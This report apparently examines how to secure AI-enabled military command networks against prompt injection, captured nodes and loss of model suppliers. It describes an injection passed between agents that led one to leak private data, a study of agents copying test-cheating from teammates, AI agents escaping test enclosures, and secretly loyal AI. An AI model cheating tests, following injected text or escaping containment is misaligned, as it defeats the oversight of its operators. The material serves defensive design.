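CaMeL stopped nearly all the injection attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of test tasks, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). However, CaMeL does not check whether information is true. If an intercepted message gives a false position for an enemy boat, the quarantined model will extract that position and the program will use it. Untrusted data can also determine which branch of the program runs. If the program has the planner send a patrol boat whenever a report mentions a missile craft, an opponent can trigger the patrol by planting such a report.

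The protection also weakens when several agents work together. In an experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, one agent read a database, a second coordinated the work and a third sent notifications. Each used CaMeL. The coordinating agent never followed the hostile text in the database, but its message to the third agent included a summary containing that text. The third agent treated the whole message as a trusted request and sent private data to an outsider.

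They prove that this weakness is general. An agent that reads untrusted data can pass it to another agent, directly or through the agent that coordinates them. If agents can include what they have read in requests to others, some task will always turn untrusted data into an instruction. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into instructions, which the receiving agent's privileged model reads, and values from untrusted sources, which that model cannot see. The interpreter rejects any message that mixes the two.

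The comparison of the designs used five AI models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Each model faced 949 attack cases in each design, and a separate test measured how many professional tasks the agents completed when not under attack.

| Measure | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, average of five models | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Successful attacks, most vulnerable model | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
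| Change in tasks completed, average of five models | – | −21.6 points | −24.8 points |
| Change in tasks completed, two strongest models | – | −13.4 points | −14.3 points |

Even with the strongest models, multi-CaMeL agents completed about 14 fewer tasks per 100. One reason is that the privileged model must write its program before the data is read, so it cannot adapt to what the data contains. In a command system, many of these unfinished tasks would be failures to act.

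The zero in the last column is less informative than it looks, because the attacks came from a fixed set. GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without CaMeL, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that it would resist attackers who adapt. Multi-CaMeL's design is a better reason to trust it, because it keeps hostile text out of the privileged model's instructions however an attacker words it.

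CaMeLoT, which Nikolaou and colleagues developed partly at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, checks the privileged model's program before any tool runs. It maps every path the program could take and tests the map against rules about the order of events. For example, a rule might require the commander's approval before any fire order. If a path breaks the rule, the model receives that path as feedback and rewrites the program. The map simplifies loops, so the check may reject some safe programs.

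Rules about trusted sources are harder to write for a command system than for an office assistant. An office assistant can refuse to send money to an account number it found in an email. But every target position in the coastal command comes from sensors that an opponent can try to deceive, so a similar rule would block every strike. Someone has to decide which sensors to trust, or the commander has to confirm each position.

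### Improper behaviour that spreads between agents

Agents can also copy improper behaviour from one another when no attacker is involved. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Agents had instructions to report any problem they could not complete and not to cheat, for example by writing code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer.

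With one OpenAI model, 7 per cent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94 per cent of agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Copying may not explain all of this gap, because in a separate experiment some agents cheated after seeing only honest teammates fail. The experiments that changed only the shared record are stronger evidence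 of copying.

Rejecting cheats did not stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. This may be because agents can learn a method that passes the test even from a rejected cheat.

Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. In the networks, early warnings held cheating to 12 per cent after three rounds. In teams, 20 per cent of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82 per cent when the record already showed the cheat as accepted.

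None of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks involved programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the rates in a command system could be very different.

A similar problem could arise in a command system if one planning agent skips a slow check of the no-strike list and its plan is still approved. If a shared memory stores that plan as a good example, other agents may skip the check too. The system should mark a plan as approved only after a check that the agents cannot influence. It could also keep rejected plans out of the shared memory, although Vaid did not test whether this works.

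Starting each task with a fresh agent may also help. Agents that had seen cheating accepted cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the corresponding rates were 39 and 32 per cent.

These results also affect redundancy. If three AI reviewers can read one another's verdicts before voting, two may repeat the third's mistake. Each reviewer should submit its verdict before seeing the others'.

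### Barriers in the coastal command

With a single fusion component, the coastal command has ten machines: three sensors, the fusion component, the planner, the commander's console, the order gateway, the missile battery and two patrol boats. If all of them shared an open network, there would be 90 one-way connections between them (10 × 9). The command needs only 16:

- three from the sensors to the fusion component;
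- two from the radars to the gateway, for the rule about a vessel's speed;
- two from the fusion component, to the planner and the console;
- two between the planner and the console, one in each direction;
- one from the console to the gateway;
- three from the gateway to the battery and the boats;
- three from the battery and the boats back to the console, for status reports.

Removing the other 74 connections takes away most of an intruder's routes. The command can then add barriers to those that remain.

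| Barrier | What it blocks | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| One-way links from the sensors | An intruder in the fusion component who tries to alter the radars | False radar echoes |
| Separate machines for the fusion component and the planner | A crash or a stuck program | Wrong labels |
| A planner with separate privileged and quarantined models | Hidden instructions in a document | False statements in the document |
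| A guard between the planner and the console | Anything except listed actions with valid fields | A bad proposal in the correct format |
| A gateway with its own machine and keys | An order that comes directly from the planner | An order that a deceived commander has approved |

Some AI agents got out of their test enclosures in 2026, so the command has to test its barriers rather than assume they work. As HACMS did, it could give a red team full control of the planner and see whether the team can alter a radar track or send an order. An intruder who captures the gateway could still forge orders, unless the units limit which orders they accept.

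Even if every barrier works, a fault or an intruder can still spread in four ways. One is through a shared model. If the fusion component and the planner use the same model, a single image with a hidden trigger could make both go wrong. The image reaches both through permitted connections, and the two copies never need to communicate. Using different models would reduce this risk, although models from different suppliers often share errors.

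A fault can also spread through shared data. If the fusion component, the planner and the gateway all use the same chart, an outdated entry reaches all three through their normal updates. The command could have someone outside the usual supply chain compare the chart with recent photographs.

Maintainers cross every barrier as part of their job. A technician who updates all ten machines from one laptop can infect all ten, and so can anyone who has tampered with the laptop. In the final HACMS test, infected maintenance equipment could not take the helicopter out of its permitted area because it could not reach the verified software that enforced the limit. The coastal command could protect the gateway in a similar way by assigning it separate maintenance staff and equipment.

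The last path between subsystems runs through the commander. A false statement in an intercepted document can pass through the planner into a well-formed proposal, which becomes a genuine order when the commander approves it. No guard can block this path without also blocking the commander's real decisions. The console can make the deception easier to notice by showing the raw radar track beside the proposal and by using CaMeL's labels to mark each statement that came from an intercepted document.

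## How can a command network be built so that one captured node cannot turn the whole force?

Even with every barrier in place, an intruder who captured the coastal command's order gateway could forge orders to the missile battery and both patrol boats. The machines receiving them would carry out any order with the gateway's mark, while a human crew might question an order to sink a fishing boat. Torges (2026) argues in *Single points of failure in military AI command* that armed forces lose this protection as machines replace people. He wrote the article for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI.

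### Obedient machines and fewer points of control

Orders in an armed force become more detailed as they move down the chain of command. In Torges's example, "Take and hold this island" becomes orders to steer a ship to certain coordinates, prepare the landing craft and engage a particular target. The force acts as one because subordinates nearly always obey. But they can question an order that doesn't fit what they see, delay a reckless one or refuse one that is plainly unlawful, so a corrupt order may stop partway down.

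Suppose a general who wants to seize power needs 20 company commanders to obey, and each would independently refuse 20 per cent of the time. All 20 would obey only about 1 time in 100 (0.8²⁰). If obedient machines replaced 18 of them, the plot would succeed whenever the remaining two both obeyed, which is 64 times in 100 (0.8²). Real officers influence one another, so the two figures would be closer together, but replacing officers with machines would still help the general.

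Torges sees automation replacing people from the lowest layers of command upward. In the "loyal wingman" model, one crewed aircraft directs several drones, replacing pilots who could have refused orders. A drone "mothership" can already take an order such as suppressing the air defences in a sector and divide the work among a swarm. Higher layers could follow until one person commands a fully automated force. The danger grows well before then, because it depends on how few nodes control a decisive share of the force. Torges expects competition to push states toward automation, since automated forces could provide more capability at lower cost.

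Three kinds of attacker could exploit concentrated control of a force. An outsider could hack a node, an insider could use legitimate authority to stage a coup, and an AI system could pursue goals its builders did not intend. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warned in *AI-Enabled Coups* that leaders could make AI systems loyal to themselves alone, and that a system could be secretly loyal to someone else.

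Torges proposes three safeguards, which he draws from nuclear command:

- Integrity of command means that units act only on genuine orders. It relies on cryptographic authentication and on hardening the systems that carry orders.
- Containment limits how much of the force any one node can reach, and avoids weaknesses that all the nodes share.
- Soundness of command checks genuine orders from the top. Either several parties must agree before the force acts, or units refuse orders on narrow grounds such as illegality.

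Only soundness of command helps against a commander who plans a coup. Because the commander has genuine keys and authority, authentication would make the force obey illegal orders more reliably.

### How nuclear forces authenticate an order

*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of an official Department of Defense handbook, states the basic requirement that a nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it and never otherwise. Insiders call this the "always/never rule". In normal conditions, the chance that a weapon detonates before receiving its arming signals must not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime. In an accident such as a plane crash, the limit is one in a million.

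Planners also measure the "always" side. The Nautilus Institute's *ANALYSIS OF USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) examines a 2020 instruction from US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. The instruction treats as measurable the probability that crews will receive a valid order and do everything needed to carry it out. The two aims conflict because each extra lock can jam when a genuine order arrives.

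Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King’s Weapons*, describes how an order reaches the land-based missiles:

1. The president reads a code from a plastic card, known as the "biscuit", to a command centre. The code proves the president's identity but does not unlock any weapon.
2. The command centre sends the crews an encrypted message of reportedly about 150 characters. It contains the strike plan, the launch time, authentication codes and unlocking codes.
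3. Each crew opens a safe, takes out a sealed card and compares its codes with those in the message.
4. The crew enters the plan and unlocks the missiles. At the set time, its two officers turn their keys together.

The sealed authentication card lets an honest crew recognise a forged order. A coded lock on a nuclear weapon, called a permissive action link, prevents arming or launch until someone enters the right code. The crew does not hold that code, so a dishonest crew cannot launch without an order.

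The two-person rule guards against a lone insider by allowing access to a nuclear weapon only when at least two screened people are present. Each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong.

Weapons also contain two "stronglinks", switches that block electrical energy from the detonators until each receives its own signal pattern. A human must enter the pattern for one, and the weapon cannot store it. The other usually lets energy through only when sensors confirm that the weapon is following its expected flight path. The two switches are diverse in the strict sense, because a lightning strike or a thief would have to produce two unrelated patterns. According to the Department of Defense, some weapons also have a system that lets people disable the warhead without exploding it.

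The coastal command could authenticate orders with digital signatures. The commander's device uses a secret key to compute a number from the text of the order, and each unit checks that number with a matching public key. If an intruder changes one digit of the target's coordinates, the check fails. A serial number and an expiry time let units reject a genuine order that an intruder has recorded and replayed. If the units require the commander's signature as well as the gateway's, an intruder in the gateway can still withhold orders but can no longer forge them. The signing device needs its own screen, because an intruder in the console could otherwise display one order and have the commander sign another.

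### What is secret or disputed about the nuclear precedents

Outsiders cannot check most of these details. The US government has published little about how permissive action links work, and according to the handbook, not every weapon has every control feature. Even *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), an unclassified history of weapon safety, security and use control, was marked "Official Use Only". Knight-Boyle's account relies partly on interviews with former officials, and sources differ on whether the first warning would reach the president through a formal conference or a call to a mobile phone.

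The history of "predelegation", under which presidents authorised commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons, also remains partly classified. In 1956 Eisenhower authorised their use against attacking bombers, because communications were too slow for commanders to consult the president first, and he soon extended the authority. Standing orders called "Furtherance" provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. In 1968 Johnson's advisers unanimously recommended revising these orders. The last formal authority appears to have ended in 1992, but submarine crews kept the technical ability to launch without outside codes until 1997. Better warning and communications had made it easier to return control to the president.

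### The arithmetic of containment

Suppose five command nodes each direct a fifth of a force, and an attacker has a 0.02 chance of capturing any one of them during a campaign. If all five run the same software and the attack exploits a flaw in it, the attacker captures all five with probability 0.02. If the nodes are independent, the attacker captures at least one with probability 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 0.10, but all five with probability 0.02⁵, or about 3 in a billion.

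Tests of separately built software and AI models have shown that complete independence is unrealistic. The last column below therefore uses the beta-factor model, on the assumption that a tenth of each node's risk comes from a flaw all five share.

| Nodes captured | Identical nodes | Independent nodes | One-tenth of risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| At least three | 0.02 | 0.00008 | 0.002 |
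| All five | 0.02 | 0.000000003 | 0.002 |

Diversity replaces a rare total loss with more frequent partial ones, but the average number of captured nodes stays at about 0.1 in every column. Even a small shared risk removes most of the protection against losing all five nodes, raising the chance from 3 in a billion to 1 in 500. Buying five different AI models therefore achieves little if one contractor updates them all or one server holds all their keys.

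The risk also grows over time if captured nodes go unrepaired. Suppose the 0.02 chance of capture applies each month, and nobody notices or repairs a captured node. After a year, the attacker holds any given node with probability 0.22 and all five with probability about 1 in 2,200, even if the nodes are fully independent. The figure of 3 in a billion holds only if defenders find and remove intruders every month.

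If each unit accepts orders only from its own node, capturing one of these five nodes gives an attacker control of only a fifth of the force. If every unit obeys all five, capturing any one of them gives control of the whole force, and the chance of that is about 0.10. Five diverse nodes with unlimited reach are therefore more dangerous than five identical ones. American nuclear command accepts some of this risk, adding more places from which orders can come so that it can still issue them after an attack. Two types of aircraft back up its fixed command centres, and one of them can launch land-based missiles itself if the underground crews cannot.

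Containment is also harder for armed forces than for office computers. A partition can keep an intruder's code inside one machine, but a captured fifth of an army can still fire on the rest. Even much less than half of the force may be decisive if it includes the units closest to the capital. Limits on a node's reach should therefore cover weapons as well as data, for example by restricting how many missiles it can release or where they can land.

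### When an attacker needs several nodes

Multi-party authorisation raises the number of nodes that an attacker must capture. If units act only when k of n nodes approve, the attacker must capture k nodes to force an action. Blocking an action takes n − k + 1, because the remaining nodes are then too few to approve it. With five nodes, the choices look like this:

| Approvals required | Captured nodes needed to force an action | Captured nodes needed to block one |
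|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

An American missile squadron uses the rule in the second row. According to Knight-Boyle, five crews of two officers share control of 50 missiles, and two crews' votes are enough to launch, so the missiles would still launch if three whole crews, six of the ten officers, refused. The rule protects against one rogue or captured crew but otherwise favours making sure an ordered launch happens ("always") over preventing an unauthorised one ("never"). If each crew were independently out of action one time in ten, fewer than two could vote in only about 1 case in 2,000. A rule that required all five would fail 41 per cent of the time.

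The voters must also be able to judge what they are voting on. Underground missile crews do not know why the president has ordered a launch, so they cannot tell whether the order is lawful and have to presume that it is. Only the command centre and the head of Strategic Command would know enough to object. General Robert Kehler, who once held that post, told Knight-Boyle that he could not imagine officers simply carrying out an illegal order, though he conceded that it was theoretically possible.

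This weakens Torges's contrast between people and machines, since human subordinates without information are not much of a check either. It also means that machines need their own information if they are to act as a check. A patrol boat that receives only coordinates has no basis for refusing an unlawful strike, but one with its own radar and no-strike list can at least check whether the target is at the ordered location and whether it is protected.

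Machines' refusals are also a less reliable safeguard if every unit runs the same model, because wording that deceives one copy will probably deceive the rest, whereas soldiers may each judge an order differently. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) make a similar point about commanders in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, arguing that "algorithmic monoculture" removes the differences in thinking that let people notice what shared models miss.

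### Does the comparison hold for fast, frequent orders?

No president has ordered a nuclear strike since 1945, while the Iran campaign averaged about 340 strikes a day. According to War on the Rocks, Project Maven claims to have since sped up targeting to 5,000 targets in a single day, or one every 17 seconds. If two officers each spent two minutes checking every target, the work would take 333 hours a day, or about 42 eight-hour shifts. An armed force could find that many officers, but keeping them attentive would be harder.

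The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation compares this workload with that of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who correctly dismissed a warning of American missiles in 1983. Petrov had one alarm to consider and time to doubt it. The Center argues that people who approve a thousand recommendations a day are rubber-stamping them. If so, requiring a second approver with the same workload adds little protection.

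Some critics would move human control earlier. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, argue that it is far too late to seek human approval when a system is already proposing a specific strike. The Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* places the main point of control at the design stage, when engineers can build in doctrine, rules of engagement and ethical limits. That would make the system's behaviour more consistent, but it would also give anyone who can alter the design great power over the force.

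Divided authority has drawbacks even when there are few orders. If the second approver is dead, unreachable or disagrees, the force may be unable to respond to an attack. Torges acknowledges a related loss of coherence, since units that all followed their own judgement would work at cross purposes. Enemy jamming can also prevent a drone from getting approval from one commander, let alone two. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) observes that autonomy is most useful in conditions like these, where a human fail-safe is missing.

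These objections are much weaker if several parties need to agree only on large commitments of force. There are usually hours or days to discuss whether to start a bombing campaign, but not whether to shoot down an incoming missile. Some proposals for nuclear reform draw a similar line. The security scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman would require the defence secretary to certify that a president's launch order is valid and the attorney general to certify that it is legal, but not when the country is under attack.

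The coastal command could apply this idea through a signed mandate. Each morning, the commander and a deputy would jointly authorise the battery to fire up to four missiles in a marked area, at vessels moving faster than any fishing boat, until midnight. The commander alone could then order a shot in seconds, but anything outside those limits would need both signatures again. To avoid depending on one deputy, the command could accept signatures from any two of three named officers. If each is reachable 95 per cent of the time, two particular officers are both reachable about 90 per cent of the time, but at least two of the three are reachable more than 99 per cent of the time. However, this would also give an attacker three possible pairs of officers to corrupt instead of one.

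An attacker could try to get around the mandate by splitting a large strike into many small orders. The battery must therefore keep its own count of missiles fired, because a captured gateway could report a false total. In a large force, no single battery has the count for all units, so planners would have to divide the overall limit among them in advance.

Emergency exceptions need similar care. Knight-Boyle asks who would decide whether "conditions of enemy attack" exist. In an AI-enabled system, the answer might depend on a component that the attacker controls, so a false alarm could remove the need for a second signature. American missile warning reduces this danger by comparing data from infrared satellites and ground radars, which rely on different physical principles. Exceptions can also expand, as when Eisenhower's narrow predelegation for air defence grew into much broader permissions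 within three years.

### Why commanders resist a check on themselves

Torges expects armed forces to adopt containment and integrity of command willingly, because both protect the commander's control against outsiders and faulty systems. Soundness of command, by contrast, constrains the commander, who usually has to agree to it.

Nuclear history mostly supports him. Presidents adopted coded locks, which strengthened their control over distant weapons. The armed forces resisted the locks, which reduced their freedom. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness, and the developers changed the name from "Prescribed Action Link" to "Permissive Action Link" partly to placate them. The U.S. president, however, may order a launch without anyone else's consent, even if every adviser objects, and Wellerstein (2020) finds that practically every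 nuclear-armed state leaves the decision to one head of state. The nuclear precedents for Torges's third safeguard therefore apply mainly to people below the leader.

Officials have sometimes improvised a check instead. In 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told the military to consult him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before obeying a launch order from President Nixon. General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, gave similar instructions around the end of Donald Trump's first term. Neither instruction clearly bound the people who would have carried out a launch order. Blair (2020), a missile launch officer in the Nixon years, recalls in *Loose Cannons* that security officials also put nuclear forces on high alert in 1973 while Nixon slept. Such interventions may restrain a dangerous president, but they leave it unclear who is in command, and officials could use the same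 freedom to start a crisis.

Knight-Boyle doubts that a formal second approver would work better. A defence secretary is unelected, owes the job to the president and would gain an effective veto over the commander-in-chief. Bills introduced in 2025 would require approval from Congress or certification by the defence secretary before a nuclear first strike. She expects them to struggle in Congress and concludes that "no president is likely to constrain their own authority". For AI-directed forces, ARI wants Congress to require a minimum level of human involvement in decisions to kill, but a force with one human commander could meet such a requirement and still have a single point of failure.

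Torges's distinction between welcome and unwelcome safeguards is less clear for multi-party authorisation, because a second signature also protects the commander from impersonation. In the coastal command, an intruder who stole the commander's key could fire the four missiles allowed by the morning's mandate, but would also need the deputy's key to fire a fifth.

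## What happens when the model supplier, the cloud or the link is lost?

The coastal command can lose its planner without any error or intruder. The company that supplies the model may withdraw it, the data centre that runs it may lose power, or an opponent may jam the satellite link to it. The planner then gives no answer rather than a wrong one, and the command usually fails to act.

A missing answer is easier to notice than a wrong label, unless the console keeps showing the last picture it received. A boat moving at 15 metres per second travels 900 metres in a minute, so every picture needs a visible timestamp. Voting offers no protection if all the voters depend on the same service. For example, three fusion components from one supplier will all stop working if that supplier's service stops.

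### The 2026 supplier dispute

Claude was the only AI model in the military's classified systems when the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in February 2026, according to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026). Anthropic's terms ruled out "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted contracts that allowed any lawful use. Anthropic refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion. President Trump and Hegseth announced a ban the next day. On 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

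The Pentagon argued that a supplier must not "insert itself into the chain of command", as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company's restrictions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions. He also offered to supply models at nominal cost, with engineers' support, until the military had replaced them, according to The Washington Times (2026).

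On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX to deploy their AI on its secret and most highly classified networks, and it added Oracle hours later. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the aim was "diversity of supply". Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) noted that some contracts were unfinished and that the announcements gave no dates for when the models would be available.

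A different part of the government then cut off two Anthropic models without notice. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to immediately bar foreign nationals from its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Some government-approved organisations regained access to Mythos 5 in late June, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and general access returned the next day.

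The Pentagon missed its end-of-August target for removing Claude because Claude was built into several systems, according to the South Korean outlet iNews24. On 10 September, Michael said that about 90 per cent of the work had moved and that Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By 5 October, the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to a BBC report published by Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

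A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September. In a separate, earlier case, a judge found that the Pentagon had acted illegally (Broadband Breakfast, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Former officials were still asking the appeals court to reconsider in late October (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, 2026).

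### What is known about the effect on military users

The clearest evidence of disruption comes from March. In a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times (2026), a Pentagon official said staff were doing some of Claude's former tasks, such as searching large datasets, by hand in Microsoft Excel. Developers faced losing the agents they had built. Some staff delayed giving up Claude, and others prepared to return to it if the two sides settled. Claude was still in use for the Iran campaign then.

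Later accounts are more favourable, but they come from people with an interest in the switch going well. Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found xAI's Grok much faster than both, but an IT contractor had complained in March that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had not hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). None of these accounts includes measurements from before and after the switch, so its effect on the speed or accuracy of military work is unknown. It is also not publicly known whether the June withdrawal interrupted any military work.

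### Why a second supplier may not be a working backup

Replacing the model itself can be quick. A source close to Palantir called it "simple" in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Adapting everything that people have fitted to the old model is slower.

Instructions, or prompts, are one example. From early March, the Pentagon had 25 heavy users of AI in five theatre commands try models from OpenAI, Google and others. A senior official said in The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026) that the models responded differently to the same prompts, and that users got the best results by varying the prompts for each model. The official declined to release any scores. The trial ran on a platform separate from Maven, so good results there would not show that a model worked with Maven's data and tools.

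The tools that connect a model to other software can take longer to replace than prompts. Maven used prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool, and one source told Reuters that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. The Pentagon's general AI portal, GenAI.mil, shows how little a model can do without such connections. It offers Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, but one official told Vincent that it had no interface for other software to call them. Using a private Claude subscription at home, the official could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems.

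Operators also form habits around the mistakes of one model. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, worries that people will keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement makes new ones. In the coastal command, staff who know that the old planner confuses two channel markers would check those markers carefully but might miss that the new planner misreads tide tables.

Tests have to be repeated as well. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the Pentagon has not expanded its evaluation staff and facilities to match its move from one supplier to eight. The Pentagon's January strategy also requires it to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release.

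Having eight suppliers also does not mean having eight interchangeable models. Michael described Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as infrastructure companies. Two models that run in the same data centre share a single point of failure, and models from different suppliers often make the same mistakes.

Suppose the coastal command's satellite link works 99 per cent of the time, the data centre 99.5 per cent and the supplier's service 99.9 per cent. The planner needs all three, so if they fail independently it is available for

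0.99 × 0.995 × 0.999 = 0.984

or 98.4 per cent of the time. It is missing for about 11.5 hours in a 30-day month. A second supplier that uses the same link and data centre would save only about 40 minutes of this. A smaller model on a local machine that works 99 per cent of the time would leave the command without any model for only about 7 minutes a month, provided that nothing disables the link and the local machine together.

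These averages describe ordinary breakdowns. Fable 5 was withdrawn for 19 days, and a service withdrawn for that long is available for less than 95 per cent of that year even if it never breaks down. A second supplier is much more valuable against a withdrawal of that length than against ordinary breakdowns, if the command can switch to it.

### Cold, warm and hot standby

Engineers classify backups by how close they are to taking over. The times in the table are illustrative.

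| Standby | State of the backup model | Time to take over | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | Stored or under contract, but not running | Hours to months | It may not work when someone starts it |
| Warm | Running, but without the current picture | Minutes | It must catch up on recent events |
| Hot | Receiving the same live data and answering the same requests | Seconds | It costs as much to run as the main model, and one bad input can disable both |

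The second inertial unit on Ariane 5 was a hot standby, running alongside the first, and it failed on the same input. A supplier whose contract is unfinished and whose model is not on the network is not yet even a cold standby, which would be in place but need starting before it could take over.

A standby that the coastal command could rely on would need four things:

- **Equivalent accreditation.** The backup must already have permission to run on the same network and handle the same secrets. A contractor told Reuters that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. Maven's switch was faster than that, but it still took far longer than a command under attack could wait.
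- **Regular use.** The command could send the backup one in ten of its real requests. Staff would then learn its quirks, and an expired password or a broken connection would show up on an ordinary day.
- **Measured performance on the same tasks.** With 200 requests a day, the backup would handle 20. It would need 15 days without an error to reach the roughly 300 cases that support a claimed error rate below 1 per cent. Someone has to check each answer, and users' preferences are no substitute.
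- **A rehearsed switch.** Staff should disconnect the main model during exercises and time the change. If it takes two minutes, a boat moving at 15 metres per second covers another 1.8 kilometres. The monitor would then have to alert the commander when the boat was 10.4 kilometres away instead of 8.6.

### Stepping down in stages

Even a good standby can fail, so designers also plan for graceful degradation, in which a system keeps working after losing some of its parts and loses function in proportion to the damage. *Graceful Degradation* (Czarnecki and Chamberlain, 2013) gives the example of the cruiser USS San Francisco, which took 45 hits in a night battle off Guadalcanal in November 1942. A shell struck the bridge, and the senior surviving officer moved command to a second post. When another shell disabled that post, command returned to the bridge, which was then hit again. The ship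 lost its electronic communications, but the crew restored steering and engine control, and the guns kept firing under local command.

The gun crews could do this because they had the equipment and training to work without the bridge. Suppose the coastal command's AI components normally use large models in a distant data centre. Its equivalent ladder might look like this:

| Step | What the command loses | Signal for moving to this step |
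|---|---|---|
| 1. Full cloud models | Nothing | Normal operation |
| 2. Smaller local models | Analysis of long documents and comparison of many plans; more vessels labelled "unknown" | The cloud misses three test messages in 15 seconds, or the supplier revokes access |
| 3. Rule-based software | All labels from images and all drafted plans; radar tracks, speed checks and the no-strike list remain | A local model crashes or gets a built-in test case wrong |
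| 4. Manual procedure | Automatic tracking and checks; staff plot contacts on a chart and send orders by radio with paper codes | The software stops, or its radar picture is more than 30 seconds old |

The signals that show a failure must not depend on the part that has failed. A cloud model cannot send a warning over its own link when that link is down, so a simple local program has to send the test messages and count the replies.

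The last step needs a limit on workload. If an operator takes two minutes to plot and identify a vessel and must update each one every ten minutes, that operator can follow five vessels. With 25 in the area, two operators could follow only ten, so they would have to watch those heading for the harbour and ignore most of the others. They would manage fewer if they were out of practice.

Losing a component should never widen anyone's authority to fire, because an opponent could then jam the link to remove a check. The battery's morning mandate, which limits its fire to vessels faster than any fishing boat, can stay in force through the first three steps because the speed check uses radar alone. The mandate should lapse at the manual step, so that a shot again needs two people's approval. This makes a wrongful action less likely but a failure to act more likely.

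The command needs rules for returning to the cloud models too. If a weak link fails and recovers every minute, the command could spend its time switching back and forth. It should wait until the link has held for perhaps ten minutes, much as a Simplex monitor waits before it returns control. The cloud models also need an update on what happened during the outage, including how many missiles the battery has fired.

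Lower steps exist only if someone keeps them in working order. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026), the Pentagon's AI chief said Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used for analysing data. One system is probably easier to use and secure than ten, but if the old ones are gone, losing Maven means losing all their functions at once. Czarnecki and Chamberlain warn more generally that designers who optimise a system for efficiency tend to remove the redundancy that would have helped it survive a shock.

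### Running AI tools without the cloud

The US Marine Corps is looking for ways to keep AI tools running when it loses the cloud (Tucker, 2026, *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running*). The software company Ditto says it can build such a network from "whatever transports the customer brings", meaning whichever radios or other connections a unit already has. In the coastal command, the network could let the patrol boats and the battery share radar tracks directly when the satellite link is down.

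The network only moves data, though, and a model still has to run on a machine nearby. A model with 8 billion weights, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 4 gigabytes and fits on a good laptop. One with a trillion weights takes up 500 gigabytes and needs a rack of specialised chips, with enough power and cooling to run them. A patrol boat will therefore usually have a weaker model than headquarters.

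Another advantage of a local copy of a model with downloadable weights is that its supplier cannot switch it off remotely. The Pentagon's May agreements for its classified networks also covered open-source models, which Michael called a new effort for the department. The supplier can still stop updating the model, and a government can order its forces to remove it, as the Pentagon did with Claude.

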